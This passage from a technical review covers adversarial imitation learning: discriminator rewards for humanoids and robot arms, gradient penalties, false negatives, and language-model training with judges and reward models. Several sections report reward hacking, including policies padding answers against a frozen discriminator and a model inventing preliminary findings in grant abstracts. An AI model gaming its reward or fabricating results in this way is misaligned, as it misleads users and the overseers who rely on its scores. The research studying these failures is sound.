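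In some of the experiments, the style reward clearly discouraged unfamiliar motion. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to move at target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. It earned 90% of the maximum task reward when the training clips showed walking, jogging and running. With walking clips alone, it never learned to run and earned 46%. In another experiment, they added clips of people getting up from the ground, and the character learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forward. No clip contained that movement, but it got the character back on its feet sooner. Since the discriminator scores one transition at a time, the roll may have combined familiar transitions in a new way, or the discriminator may have given high scores to new ones.

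Robotics researchers still use the same reward formula. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) trains a separate discriminator for each of four dodging directions. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the style reward a weight of 0.1 and the task reward a weight of 0.9, whereas Peng and colleagues weighted them equally.

### Pausing the policy

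In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable AMP's scores are. They trained a humanoid to walk for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then froze the policy and kept training the discriminator. They ran the frozen policy several times and recorded its rewards. The rewards varied widely, and their range differed greatly between the three stopping points, with a narrower range for policies trained longer. Diwan and colleagues attribute this narrowing to a growing overlap between the policy's motion and the data.

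Some of the spread may be legitimate, though they treat all of it as a fault in the reward. Even a perfect reward would give an unchanged policy varying scores, because the policy starts from different poses and takes better and worse steps. The test also used the ordinary classification loss instead of least squares, and that loss lets the raw output take very large values.

In a separate test, Diwan and colleagues came closer to measuring extrapolation by adding increasing amounts of random noise to recorded motion and having the discriminator score the result. The average score fell as the motion moved further from the data. But at any given distance, the standard deviation of the scores was large compared with their mean, so the score for a single movement was a poor guide to its distance from the data. Random noise is also a fairly easy case, because training steers a policy's departures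 from the data towards whatever scores well.

Diwan and colleagues also repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment, retraining the discriminator against a paused policy. It reached perfect accuracy in at most 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's motion dropped to zero, even when the policy had trained on 5 million samples. In normal training the discriminator seldom reaches this point, because the policy keeps changing. They suggest that these changes may make adversarial training workable, but leave the question open.

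### A reward learned from noised data

NEAR, their alternative, has no discriminator. Before the policy starts training, NEAR adds random noise to the recorded transitions at 50 levels, from very strong to almost none. A network then learns an energy function, which assigns a number to any transition. Training adjusts the function so that its slope at each noised transition points towards the original. In Diwan and colleagues' sign convention, the energy is high near the data and decreases smoothly with distance from them, so it can serve directly as the reward.

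Strong noise covers the clumsy movements of an untrained policy but blurs the details of the recorded motion, while weak noise preserves the details but leaves the network untrained on transitions far from the data. The program therefore begins with the energy for the strongest noise, moves to weaker noise as the policy's average reward rises, and moves back if the reward falls too far. Diwan and colleagues prove that the energy is smooth within the region that the noised samples cover; outside it, the network is extrapolating again. They found that the reward often dropped at the later switches to weaker noise, and they think part of the policy's motion had fallen outside the covered region.

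The energy also differs from a realism score because it is learned from the data alone, with no negative examples. It estimates how close a movement is to the recordings, but not whether the policy produces that movement too often. The reward therefore doesn't stop a policy from repeating the most typical movement.

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six motions, training each method five times per motion. The pose error is the average distance between the character's body and the recorded body after aligning their timing, so lower is better. For smoothness, values closer to the recording's are better.

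| Motion | Clips | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −5.4 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | −7.2 | −9.7 | −3.8 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −6.9 | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.6 | −8.1 | −12.3 |
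| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | −4.7 | −13.8 | −4.7 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | −5.6 | −3.2 | −3.4 |

AMP had lower pose error on four motions and tied with NEAR on walking, while NEAR was closer to the recorded smoothness on four. AMP's advantage in pose error was largest on the two motions with only one clip each. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to learn the distribution of the data, which is hard from one clip, whereas a discriminator only has to tell two samples apart.

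The ± figures show how much the five runs differed. For pose error, they are larger for NEAR on five of the six motions, which counts against a method promoted mainly for its stability. They don't measure stability within a run, and Diwan and colleagues do show an AMP policy that walked worse for a while in the middle of training. Their program computed these measures on the 20 episodes with the highest reward, so the table may leave out failures of both methods.

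With a task reward added, policies trained with NEAR earned more than those trained with AMP for walking to a target (2.75 against 2.23) and for running to one (1.74 against −0.15). AMP policies earned slightly more for reaching a target and punching it (3.85 against 3.60). Overall, AMP's noisy score did about as well as NEAR's smooth energy, most likely because AMP's discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest mistakes.

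A fixed reward can also stop being informative once the policy is fairly good. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) reports this for RED, which also learns its reward before the policy trains. Once the agents resembled the expert to some degree, they earned the same reward at nearly every step and stopped improving.

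### Limiting the slope of the score

A more common remedy is to keep the discriminator and limit how steeply its score can change. A function is k-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most k for each unit of distance between two inputs. Programs usually approximate this limit with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[ ( ‖∇D‖ − k )² ]

Here ‖∇D‖ is the slope of the score at a sampled input and λ is the strength of the penalty. The designer chooses k and where to sample the inputs.

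Peng and colleagues set k to zero and apply the penalty only at real transitions, so that the score is flat there. In the walking example, the score is still rising at 1.8 metres per second, which rewards the policy for overshooting the data; a flat score removes that incentive. Peng and colleagues found that without the penalty, performance fluctuated strongly during training and the final motion had visible flaws. The penalty mattered more than any other component they tested. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) still lists gradient penalties among the usual ways to stabilise AMP, along with limits on the discriminator's raw output.

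A limit on the slope does not make the discriminator penalise unfamiliar sequences. A discriminator that gave every sequence a score of 1 would satisfy the limit. Near the data, the limit prevents scores from falling sharply. If a real transition scores 0.9 and the slope never exceeds 1, any transition within a distance of 0.3 must score at least 0.6. The policy therefore gets partial credit for coming close, which it would lose if the discriminator separated real and generated transitions perfectly. Far from the data, the limit has no effect, because D lies between 0 and 1 and two inputs more than one unit apart can therefore have any scores.

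How much the penalty helps depends on the learning algorithm. Blondé and colleagues studied off-policy training, which reuses old episodes and relies on a critic. Their agents came close to the expert with the penalty but learned almost nothing without it. Agents trained only on recent episodes reached top performance without the penalty, though it sped up learning on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. On Ant and HalfCheetah, these agents peaked earlier without it. Their explanation is that a critic learns partly from its own predictions, so a narrow peak in the reward becomes a peak in predicted value, and training then pushes the policy towards that peak. In a much larger study, Orsini and colleagues found that general-purpose methods such as dropout and weight decay often do as well as a gradient penalty.

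The penalty's effect also depends on where it is applied. Blondé and colleagues compared sampling around real steps, around the policy's steps, and along straight lines between the two, each time with k = 1. Sampling along the lines worked best overall. They think this is because the penalty then makes the score rise gradually from the policy's behaviour to the expert's, and the lines shorten as the policy improves. In the other two versions, the samples are spread as widely at the end of training as at the beginning, so many fall where the policy will never go.

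Blondé and colleagues also calculate what a smooth reward does for the critic. Suppose the slope of the reward is at most δ everywhere. Let A be the most that the next state can change per unit change in the current state and action, and B the most that the policy's action can change per unit change in the state. For a deterministic policy and environment, the slope of the total discounted reward is then at most

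δ / (1 − γ√C),  with C = A²(1 + B²)

provided that γ√C is below 1. Their own bound is smaller, δ/√(1 − γ²C) with C = A² · max(1, B²), but the proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths. This fails when the vectors are equal, for example. The difference can be considerable: with γ = 0.99 and √C = 0.9, the corrected bound is 9.2δ, while their formula would give 2.2δ for the same C. If √C is above about 1.01, neither formula gives any limit for an endless episode. A legged robot could easily be in that range, because a small push can grow into a fall.

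The calculation also assumes that the limit on the reward holds along every trajectory, and Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that it probably does not. The penalty acts only near the inputs that the program samples, and an exploring policy can step outside that area at any time. They therefore propose also penalising the policy for choosing actions where the reward breaks the limit. This would keep the policy away from places where the score is steep, but not from places where it is wrong without being steep.

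## Good sequences that are scored as fake

Suppose a robot arm learns to lift a red block from 100 recordings of people doing it by remote control. The robot lifts the block cleanly, but the discriminator gives the episode a low score. The robot may have gripped the block from the side, when every person gripped it from above. Or a blue block in the background may be in a position that never appears in the recordings, though this is irrelevant to the task. Or the episode may look just like the recorded ones, but the training program labelled it "fake" because the policy produced it. The unusual grip is a real difference from the data. The other two causes are faults in what the discriminator learns, and researchers have found partial remedies for both.

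### Successes with the wrong label

Adversarial training labels every policy episode as a negative, however good it is. This does little harm early on, when the policy nearly always fails. Later, many episodes succeed but are still labelled as negatives. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of these episodes, which they call false negatives, in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

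An ideal discriminator would still score successes above failures as the policy improves. Suppose every demonstration succeeds and all successes look alike. The ideal score for a success is 0.67 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.5 when it always succeeds, while a failure scores 0. But a real discriminator can keep reducing its training loss by learning details of the demonstrations that are unrelated to success. A successful episode may then score as low as a failed one.

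Żołna and colleagues measured the damage in BabyAI, a grid world in which a policy follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator receives the instruction and the whole episode, and the policy gets its reward only at the end. In a diagnostic experiment, they used the environment's true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples, but never gave that reward to the policy. The table shows success rates with 1/64 of the demonstrations that behavioural cloning needs to solve each task, which is about 2,000 for GoToLocal.

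| Method | GoToLocal (%) | PickupLoc (%) | PutNextLocal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| GAIL, successes removed from negatives | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| GAIL, swapped instructions | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

Removing the false negatives was the only change between the second and third rows, so this is strong evidence that they were lowering GAIL's performance. The last row shows a practical method that does not need the true reward. It pairs each policy episode with a different, randomly chosen instruction before passing it to the discriminator. An episode in which the policy went to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the red ball", so it is a valid negative example. A second discriminator, trained to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, supplies part of the reward.

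Training the discriminator on the policy's own episodes still matters. One variant used only demonstrations with swapped instructions as negatives, so the discriminator was never trained on the policy's episodes. Without the second discriminator, this variant reached only 53.1% on PutNextLocal with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. The policy seems to have exploited errors in the discriminator that training on its episodes would have corrected.

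### The policy's output as a mixture

Swapping instructions works only when there are several possible goals. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, propose a more general correction. They treat the demonstrations as successes and the policy's output as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in that mixture. The loss for calling a sequence fake is −log(1−D), and its average over the policy's output splits into two parts:

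E_policy[ −log(1−D) ] = η · E_success[ −log(1−D) ] + (1 − η) · E_failure[ −log(1−D) ]

The discriminator should train only on the failure part, but nobody has marked which episodes failed. If the policy's successes resemble the demonstrations, however, the demonstrations can stand in for them. Subtracting their share leaves an estimate of the failure part, and the corrected loss is

L = η · E_demo[ −log D ] + max( −β, E_policy[ −log(1−D) ] − η · E_demo[ −log(1−D) ] )

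The maximum is needed because the true loss on failures cannot be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero by memorising the demonstrations. When the estimate falls below −β, where β is a small tolerance, the program reverses the update for that term.

For example, suppose half of the policy's episodes succeed, η is 0.5 and β is 0. One discriminator sorts episodes by success, and another has memorised the demonstrations.

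| | Sorts by success | Has memorised the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Score for demonstrations | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for the policy's successes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score for the policy's failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary loss | 1.31 | 0.21 |
| Estimated loss on failures | 0.05 | −1.05 |

The ordinary loss is much lower for the discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations, even though its scores don't reward the policy more for success than for failure. Under the corrected loss, the impossible value of −1.05 triggers the reversal, which raises the scores of the policy's episodes relative to those of the demonstrations.

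The ideal score under the corrected loss is η·p/g, up to a maximum of 1, where p and g are a sequence's probabilities under the data and the policy. In the example, a success has p = 1 and g = 0.5, so with η = 0.5 it scores 1 instead of 0.67. If the policy later succeeds every time but η stays at 0.5, the score falls to 0.5, the same as without the correction. A success by a method missing from the demonstrations has p = 0, so it scores 0 for any η. The correction therefore helps only if the policy succeeds in the same ways as the demonstrators.

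Xu and Denil tested the method on a walking task and on a simulated arm that learned from camera images. Every version did nearly as well as the expert at walking. When the arm had to lift a toy banana, the version with the corrected loss came close to the expert and learned much faster than GAIL. On a harder stacking task, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version performed much better at its peak but fell short of the expert.

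Xu and Denil also tracked how the discriminators classified held-out demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of them correctly as training went on, while still classifying its training demonstrations correctly. With the corrected loss, it classified every demonstration in both sets correctly. Even with the correction, the policy's performance on both arm tasks eventually declined. Xu and Denil kept η fixed, although they point out that it should rise as the policy improves, and a fixed η would produce the falling score described above. When η was too low, the discriminator classified nearly everything as failure, and when it was too high, nearly everything as success.

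In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) apply the same idea to the demonstrations, treating them as the unlabelled mixture when an unknown share is poor.

### Irrelevant details

Memorisation is easiest when the discriminator's input is full of details that don't affect the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. The score was the number of steps, out of 200, in which the task was solved. A strengthened version of GAIL scored about 165 at lifting a block, but about 30 when two more blocks, irrelevant to the task, were in view.

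The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations near 1, but scored 25 new ones below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them. In another test, the policy trained from starting positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could not use the positions to tell the two apart, and the policy did much better. Relying on starting positions is especially damaging because the robot cannot change them, so none of its actions can improve that part of the score.

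Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, before either the person or the robot has done much. If the discriminator can tell the demonstrations' early frames from the policy's with at least 50% accuracy, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on those frames, which makes it unlearn cues such as the colour of the gripper or the position of a spare block. TRAIL also ends a practice episode once its scores have stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, which keeps most successful behaviour out of the negative examples. The strengthened GAIL had this early stopping too, so the difference between them comes from the constraint on early frames.

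TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks, but only about 10 when the researchers stopped applying random distortions to the images, so the constraint is not enough by itself. It also cannot remove an irrelevant difference that appears only later in an episode. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the danger more generally. The training signal penalises any feature whose density ratio differs from 1, whether or not it matters, so the policy may settle into states that match the data without doing anything meaningful.

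### Joint positions without the object

Choosing the discriminator's input by hand can also exclude irrelevant details. In *TAD*, a robot policy learns to use camera images and an instruction to put objects on a plate, but its discriminator receives only the positions of eight joints at one moment. The reference data are 12,800 such samples from a more capable teacher.

The early experiments show that a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its reward is. An early version of the discriminator, which also received the robot's actions, soon told teacher from student with about 99.8% accuracy, but the student succeeded in 25.4% of episodes, no better than the 26.2% it started with. The success rate also stayed at 26.2% when the discriminator received only joint positions. It rose to 68.8% when the policy's learning rate was 25 times higher, and to 76.6% after further training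 with more updates per batch. These experiments changed several settings at once, so they do not show how much the choice of input mattered.

The joint positions leave out the object, so a robot that moved its arm like the teacher with an empty gripper could earn the same reward as one that carried the object to the plate. In one test episode, the student put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The best student had the object on the plate at the end of 58.6% of episodes, 18 points below the share in which it succeeded at some moment. The missing object data may not be the cause of this gap, because the teacher had a similar one, with 93.8% success at some moment and 77.3% at the end.

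### Methods missing from the data

Better labels and removing irrelevant details don't help a robot whose method is absent from the demonstrations. *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that a robot may be unable to reproduce the expert's movements from one state to the next if its body or surroundings obey different dynamics from the expert's. The discriminator could instead compare only the states visited, which leaves the robot free to move between them in its own way. But matching the states does not guarantee similar behaviour, and the discriminator would no longer penalise mistakes in how the robot moves between them.

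A realism reward can penalise an improvement like any other departure from the data, which is why a policy trained on it alone might seem unable to beat that data. The argument rests on three premises:

- The discriminator's input includes everything that affects quality.
- The discriminator is ideal and training runs to its optimum, so the policy's distribution over those inputs equals the data's.
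- Quality means average quality over the data as recorded.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, because two identical distributions have the same average on any measure. A policy can do better on average than its training data only if at least one premise fails.

Training can miss its optimum in a way that improves the policy. TRAIL's robots did better than the human demonstrators at lifting a block with the extra blocks present. The task score counted the steps with the block in the air, so a robot that lifted it sooner could score higher. The discriminator scored single frames, which rewards a policy for reaching the final frames early and staying there. Retraining the discriminator would normally lower the scores of frames the policy produced too often, but early stopping kept most of those frames out of its negative examples. This is probably part of why the robots could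 outperform the humans.

The average is also the wrong benchmark when the demonstrators have different strengths. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimate how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation and learn mainly from the skilled parts. Their policy can outperform even the best single demonstrator. The improvement comes from weighting the demonstrations unequally, which a plain realism score does not do. Ho and Ermon describe apprenticeship learning, an older approach that looks for a policy better than the expert on every cost function in a chosen set. A small set can let the policy improve on the expert, whereas a flexible discriminator can penalise almost any difference.

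### Scoring answers without the reasoning

In some recent language-model training, the discriminator receives only part of what the model writes. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, but most recorded answers come without such steps. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains on these answers with a method called RARO, whose discriminator never receives the reasoning. The discriminator therefore cannot penalise reasoning for being unlike the data, so the policy can reason in any form.

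The discriminator, called a critic, receives a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Each gets its own smaller reward for a tie.

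In the best settings tested for mathematics, a tie earned the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic that is less than 55% sure of either answer does better to declare a tie, which reduces false negatives. When two answers are equally good, an ordinary discriminator still has to call one of them fake, so the policy's reward is random. With a tie, the policy always gets 0.6. Removing the tie option lowered the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Showing the critic one answer at a time lowered accuracy further, to 36.9%.

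RARO's main results come from DeepMath and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. On DeepMath, the largest model reached 57.5%, 8.2 points above the best other method without a verifier but well below the 66.2% reached with one. On Countdown, RARO solved 54.4% of the puzzles, 13.7 points more than supervised training on the expert answers and close to the 57.7% reached with a verifier's reward. The policy learned to try a combination, check it and go back if the result was too high, although the expert answers contained no such search. Increasing the reasoning limit from 256 to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 61.3%, while the supervised model stayed at about 40.7%.

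RARO therefore disproves the claim that a realism reward can teach only behaviour found in the data, but it does not show that the policy's answers can be better than the expert's. In mathematics, the reference answers are meant to be correct, and the policy still gets many wrong. In a third task, writing poems, an AI judge preferred the largest model's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised training. A policy as good as the expert should win about half the time.

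### When the discriminator does receive the reasoning

If the discriminator also receives the reasoning, differences of style can affect its scores again. To avoid this, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from complete expert solutions and change the labels. They label the policy's reasoning as positive if it ends in the same answer as the expert's, and as negative otherwise. They also insert errors into some expert solutions and add these to the negatives. Both classes then contain text by the policy and text in the expert's style, so recognising which of the two produced a text does little to help the discriminator classify it.

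The resulting reward beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, although this count uses the best of three versions for each combination, which favours the method. For one model on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 85.8%. The version that scored every token reached only 38.4% in the same test, apparently because errors in individual scores made the reward noisy. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as verifier-free, but where a question has one right answer, agreement with the expert's answer serves almost the same purpose as a verifier. It also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and would be hard to apply to an essay.

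### A judge as the only reward

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) return to scoring only the final answer. Their method, RAL, uses a separate language model as the discriminator, which continues to train as the policy changes. The discriminator receives the question and one answer, and its realism score D is the only reward for a correctly formatted answer. Bou and colleagues tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure.

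| Training | Multiplication (%) | Countdown-Code (%) | Chemical formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Verifier's reward | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

With a larger judge, RAL matched or beat the verifier's reward on all three tasks, although it trained for longer. It also learned faster on chemical formulas. Bou and colleagues suggest that a model learns nothing from a verifier's yes-or-no reward when all its sampled answers to a question are wrong, while the judge still gives those answers different scores. These scores tended to be higher for answers closer to the correct one. An ideal discriminator would score every wrong answer missing from the references zero, so the judge's imperfect separation helped here. But supervised training beat every other method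 on this task, so an adversarial reward is not always worth using.

Countdown-Code also shows that hiding the reasoning does not solve the problem of methods missing from the data. A puzzle can have several correct expressions, and late in training the judge could still tell the policy's answers from the references. Bou and colleagues think this may be partly because the policy's solutions differed from the references. A correct but unusual expression could then lose reward, because the expression is part of the judge's input.

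The discriminator's input therefore determines which differences from the data it can penalise, so bad features can escape a penalty as well as good ones. In RAL's hardest test, the policy wrote abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers compared each one with the real abstract for the same title and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, which is close to chance. During training, the policy began to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, which it had to invent because it had only the title. Real abstracts also report such findings, and the discriminator had no record of the research to check them against, so an invented result could look realistic. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the discriminator, so that the discriminator could treat an invented finding as a difference from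 the data.

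## Optimising too hard against the score

RAL kept training its discriminator for as long as it trained the policy. Training a discriminator once, freezing it and using its score as the reward would take less compute, but it risks over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall.

### Fixed reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from training chat models on human preferences. The reward comes from a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists discriminators alongside reward models as fixed learned models that a policy can over-optimise, but its experiments used only reward models.

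Human judgements are expensive, so a large reward model took the place of the human judges, and its "gold" score counted as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained a policy on a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score used for training kept rising. Two formulas fitted the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

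picking the best of n samples: gold = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under the first formula and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) under the second. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

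How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the policy may use up. Once K passes log M, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It does not carry over directly to discriminators, because a preference label says which answer is better, while a discriminator's label says only where an answer came from.

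Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) still found this problem in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, when they trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. To counter this, they changed the reward during training by having a language model periodically review the policy's recent answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. This allowed useful training to continue for longer.

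### How a policy outscores the real data

Even an ideal discriminator becomes a bad reward once it is frozen. In the earlier example of four chat replies, the odd joke scored highest, at 0.91, because the policy rarely produced it. A frozen discriminator would still score the joke 0.91 however often the policy produced it, so among those four replies, the policy would get the most reward by always producing the joke. Its output would then score higher than the greeting, which is the most common real reply and scores 0.80.

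When the score comes from a trained discriminator, extrapolation errors add to the problem. A frozen discriminator has learned to reject only the negatives it was trained on. The policy soon produces outputs that resemble neither those negatives nor the real data, and some of these outputs happen to score high.

### Long answers in GAD

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen discriminator with a retrained one. Their method, GAD, trains a small language model (the student) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) from the text of its answers alone. The discriminator gives each answer a raw score s, which can be any number, and learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss is

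−log sigmoid( s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer) )

The discriminator trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is standard for reward models. The loss falls as the teacher's answer scores further above the student's. The student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its answer. Before the adversarial phase, both models warm up for one pass through the data. The student learns to copy the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to compare them with the student's.

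In the frozen version, the student had the same supervised warm-up. The discriminator trained on that student's answers for two passes through the data and then stayed fixed. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was writing excessively long answers, up to 1,300 tokens, that no longer resembled the teacher's. This did not happen over thousands of steps with a retrained discriminator.

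The evidence in this comparison is answer length, which is only an indirect sign of quality. Chi and colleagues also required answers of acceptable length when choosing which saved version of each model to evaluate, so they evidently saw length as a general concern. In their main results, GPT-4o judged quality, with a score of 50 meaning equal to a reference answer. On the main test set, the largest student scored 52.1 with GAD and 50.6 with supervised training alone, while the teacher scored 51.7. A mid-sized student scored 50.8 with the full method and 49.2 with supervised training alone, but only 49.0 with GAD without the discriminator's warm-up.

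### A length shortcut in PARED

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes in more detail how a frozen score fails. In its method, PARED, the discriminator receives only eight numbers about each answer. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by another language model, five describe the mix of topics, and one is the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so anyone can look up the weight on each. The reward is log D.

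Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1 as reference data, half written for adults and half for children, and a separate discriminator for each audience. They first trained a three-billion-parameter model on these answers with supervised learning. They then trained it further with frozen discriminators and, in a matching run, with retrained ones.

They tracked the discriminators with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen expert answer scores higher than a randomly chosen policy answer. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To assess quality, they had an AI judge compare the policy's answers with those of the original model, before this training. The win rates exclude ties.

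| Measure | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Mean length, last 50 steps (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC on held-out prompts, near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate when the discriminator does not receive length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

An AUC of 0.076 means that the frozen discriminator rated the policy's answer as more expert-like than the expert's in about 92% of pairs. But the policy's win rate had been 79.0% after supervised training, so training on the frozen score had made the policy much worse. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the policy trained with retrained discriminators 84.2% of the time.

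The weights show where the extra score came from. In the frozen discriminator for adults, length had a weight of 2.57 and its square a weight of 2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds about 2.4 to the log ratio, ignoring the products of length and other features. That is enough to raise a score from 0.5 to 0.91.

The expert answers averaged 532 tokens, slightly fewer than the policy wrote at the start, so a difference in average length cannot explain these weights. More likely, the discriminator had almost nothing to learn, because supervised training had already brought the model so close to the experts that the AUC was only 0.52. The 1,250 steps of reinforcement learning then exploited whatever slight pattern the discriminator had found.

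A second pair of runs fits this explanation. These runs started from the original model, without supervised training, where the AUC was 0.83. The frozen score did not cause runaway length, and the judge did not clearly prefer either resulting policy. A discriminator frozen when the policy is already close to the data may therefore be a worse reward than one frozen earlier, although two pairs of runs are not much evidence.

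In the control, shown in the last row of the table, the discriminator's inputs did not include length, and freezing made results worse by less than one percentage point. The damage therefore depended on length, a single feature that the policy could easily change. Removing such a feature is simple when the discriminator has only eight inputs, but GAD's discriminator takes the whole text as input, and nobody can list in advance everything it might respond to.

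Retraining did not bring the policy closer to the experts, even though the judge rated its answers higher. A statistical distance between the policy's features and the experts' rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during the retrained run. An AUC near 0.5 shows only that this simple discriminator could not distinguish the two.

### A moving target

Retraining has its own difficulties, because the reward changes with the negatives. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out how. For a given prompt, let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and q(y) the share of y among the negatives. Take two possible answers, A and B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The part of GAD's average loss that compares them is

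τ(A) · q(B) · log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(B) · q(A) · log(1 + e^d)

The slope of this expression is zero when e^d equals τ(A)·q(B) divided by τ(B)·q(A). The same holds for every pair of answers, so the ideal score is

s*(y) = log[ τ(y) / q(y) ] + a constant

This is the usual log ratio, except that the denominator, q, is the distribution of the negative examples instead of the current policy. q is the old student's distribution if the discriminator is frozen, and it changes after every update if the discriminator is retrained only on fresh answers.

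As a compromise, Ma and colleagues propose keeping a pool of recent comparisons between teacher and student and drawing half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from its fresh answers. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. With only fresh negatives, the score gap between A and B is log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time, mixing in the pool makes the negatives 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. The reward still favours A but changes less when the student's behaviour swings temporarily.

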